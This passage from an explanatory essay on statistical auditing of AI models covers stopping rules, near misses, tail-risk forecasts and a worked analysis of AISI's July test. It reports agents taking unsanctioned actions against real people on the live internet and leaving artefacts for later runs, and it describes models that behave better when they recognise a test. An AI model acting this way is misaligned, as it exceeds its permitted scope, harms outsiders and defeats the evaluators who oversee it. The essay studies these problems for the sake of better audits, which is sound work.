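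This proposal ignores the earlier results, which favours the software if it failed early in the first test, even though ignoring them seems cautious. Under the repeated-test rule, even an unrepaired system would eventually pass, whatever its failure rate, if the utility kept retesting it.

Littlewood and Wright count the old failure and assume that the repair made no difference. With a uniform prior, their Bayesian test requires 4,602 demands if there are no failures and 6,635 in total if there is one. If the failure came on demand 1,000, the repaired software needs 5,635 more clean demands, which is stricter than starting again. If it came on demand 4,602, the software needs only 2,033 more.

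They prefer to require a stated probability that the next n₀ demands will all succeed. Under this requirement, the next test is always longer than the original, however late the failure came. The two requirements also differ at the scale of an audit. With a uniform prior, 98 clean items make an auditor 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3%, and give a 95.2% chance that the next five items will be clean. If the model fails on item 98, meeting the failure-rate requirement takes 58 more clean items, while restoring the same chance of five clean items takes 102.

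For an approval that people will rely on, the second requirement makes more sense, because users are affected by what the model does next, not by a bound on its failure rate. Neither requirement accounts for a repair that makes things worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that a bad repair could raise the failure rate by any amount and that their statistical model leaves this out. In a language model the repair is often more training, which can change behaviour unrelated to the fault, so the auditor should treat the retrained model as a new version.

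Repeated repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Wright warn that running tests in batches can rule out stopping early. The utility found it convenient to test one type of emergency at a time. The first failure in such a sequence can't be treated as the first failure in a random sequence, so the testers had to run every planned demand before deciding anything. An auditor who runs prompts one category at a time can't stop early either, and would have to shuffle the prompts across categories first to do so.

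### Severity scores and near misses

Auditors can use several methods to try to learn about rare harms from more common events. The simplest is to score the severity of every answer instead of marking it pass or fail, but the average score can hide the worst cases. On a scale from 0 to 10, a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 items adds 0.001 to the average, while a trivial fault scored 1 once in 100 items adds 0.01. The auditor could instead give catastrophic answers far more weight, such as 1 for a catastrophe and almost 0 for anything else, but she would then need about 30,000 clean items to show that the average is below 0.0001, as many as if she had counted only catastrophes.

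Near misses, such as when an agent prepares a forbidden action and then abandons it, are more informative. Suppose they occur in 1% of items and 1% of them end in harm, so that harm occurs in one item in 10,000. The auditor can measure the rate of near misses with a few hundred items. But to show that fewer than 1% of them end in harm, she needs 299 near misses without harm, which takes about 29,900 items to collect.

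The auditor needs fewer test items only if she can produce near misses on purpose, for example by saving the state of a run at a near miss and restarting it many times. She should restart from many different near misses, because 299 restarts of one conversation give evidence only about that conversation.

Eshra and colleagues automate a similar idea. Their method starts with random prompts and measures the severity of each response. It keeps a fixed share of the prompts, those with the most severe responses, generates new prompts similar to them, and repeats until enough responses pass a target severity. If it keeps the top tenth at each of three stages, and a fifth of the final set passes the target, the estimated probability that a random prompt's response passes it is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

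Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated the probability of extremely long answers and, in the open models, endless repetition. Both behaviours come in degrees, so the search can always move towards something slightly worse, which it could not do for a harm with no milder form. The prompts came from random points in another model's vocabulary space, and the researchers say the probabilities should not be read as estimates for real use.

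### Forecasts from elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces only refusals in a short test may still have a small elicitation probability. They make their forecast by extrapolating from the ten highest values.

A prompt's elicitation probability p is the probability that it produces the behavior being audited, and its score is ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. Auditors can fit a line to this trend and extend it to estimate the highest elicitation probability likely in a much larger set of prompts.

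For example, suppose that in 1,000 prompts the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% above one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The straight line implies that it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then elicit the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

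Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk, which would make the forecast a kind of stopping rule.

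Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, and both sets of prompts came from the same source. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but under similar conditions. It took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and randomly assigned 30% to evaluation and 70% to deployment. Nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets, so the forecast was not tested on new kinds of requests.

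Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, picked to show a large error, the forecast for the small model Qwen3-0.6B was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the forecast covered only about eight times as many prompts as the evaluation.

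Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the scores continue along a straight line beyond the observed range and that the evaluation includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the evaluation, the line describes only the other prompts.

One proposal is to train the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. An auditor would have to test such a model on her own prompts, because the developer has trained it to do well on the measurement she intends to use.

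For now, these forecasts are better grounds for a pause than for an approval. The auditor can use a high forecast to decide where to test next, and if it is wrong, she wastes only some test items. But no guarantee comparable to Ville's inequality limits the error in a low forecast, and Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can be too low for every model tested.

### Items unlike real use, and models that recognise a test

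These sample sizes are valid only if the items resemble real use. The reactor's owner had a simulator that all parties accepted as representative, but an auditor of a general-purpose model rarely has one. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can differ greatly between users, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose an auditor leaves medication questions out of her items, and the model fails on nothing else. The SPRT approves the model after 145 clean items, even if medication questions cause failures in 3% of all real uses.

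Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model fails 3% of the time in real use, but recognises 80% of the audit's items as tests and never fails on those. It then fails only 0.6% of audit items, and the SPRT approves it more than 99% of the time. Adding more items like these would make the 0.6% estimate more precise but would not reveal the 3% failure rate.

The bias can also go the other way, because an agent that thinks its surroundings are fictional may do things it would not do if it believed they were real. AISI could not establish how far the agents in its July test believed their surroundings were fictional, and describes the evidence so far as "a mixed picture".

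An auditor can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by comparing its failure rates on items taken from real conversations and items written for the audit. If the rates differ, she should rely on the real items. If they don't, the model may treat both kinds alike, or it may recognise both as tests, and she can't find out which by adding more items of the same kinds.

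### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's July incident is a rare case in which an evaluator published counts. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence that they caused real-world harm. AISI and a second independent tester disclosed incidents of this kind on 4 August 2026, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

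AISI did not test these counts against a tolerated rate, but the halting bet from the running example can show how strong such evidence would be. Treating each run as an item and each run with an unsanctioned action as a failure gives an e-value against a 1% failure rate of

3¹⁰ × (0.97/0.99)¹¹² ≈ 6,000.

The e-value remains valid even though AISI ended the runs because of what it had seen. The result is 300 times the threshold of 20. However, it pools seven models that behaved very differently:

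| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | E-value against a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 9,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0.4 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 6,000 |

The pooled figure is evidence only that at least one of the models exceeded 1%. Almost all of that evidence comes from Mythos 5, and there is practically none against the other models.

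Even the figure for Mythos 5 assumes that the runs were independent, but one agent left messages, accounts and files on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI also traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. If the nine Mythos 5 runs counted as one event, the pooled e-value would drop from 6,000 to about 0.9. The correct value is probably between these two, but the published counts aren't enough to determine it.

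The test conditions also limit how widely the result applies. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so it was not testing the models as the public uses them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it went beyond its limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Evaluators are also more likely to publish detailed counts after something has gone wrong, which creates a selection effect.

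These counts would therefore be a poor basis for a permanent decision about either model, although they amply justify the pause. AISI responded by tightening its controls on internet access, checking that its tasks are solvable as intended, and adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. The monitoring matters most for stopping early. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July through general security monitoring. A rule to stop at the first action against an outsider could have ended the test up to three days earlier, but only if a person or program had been checking the runs as they happened.
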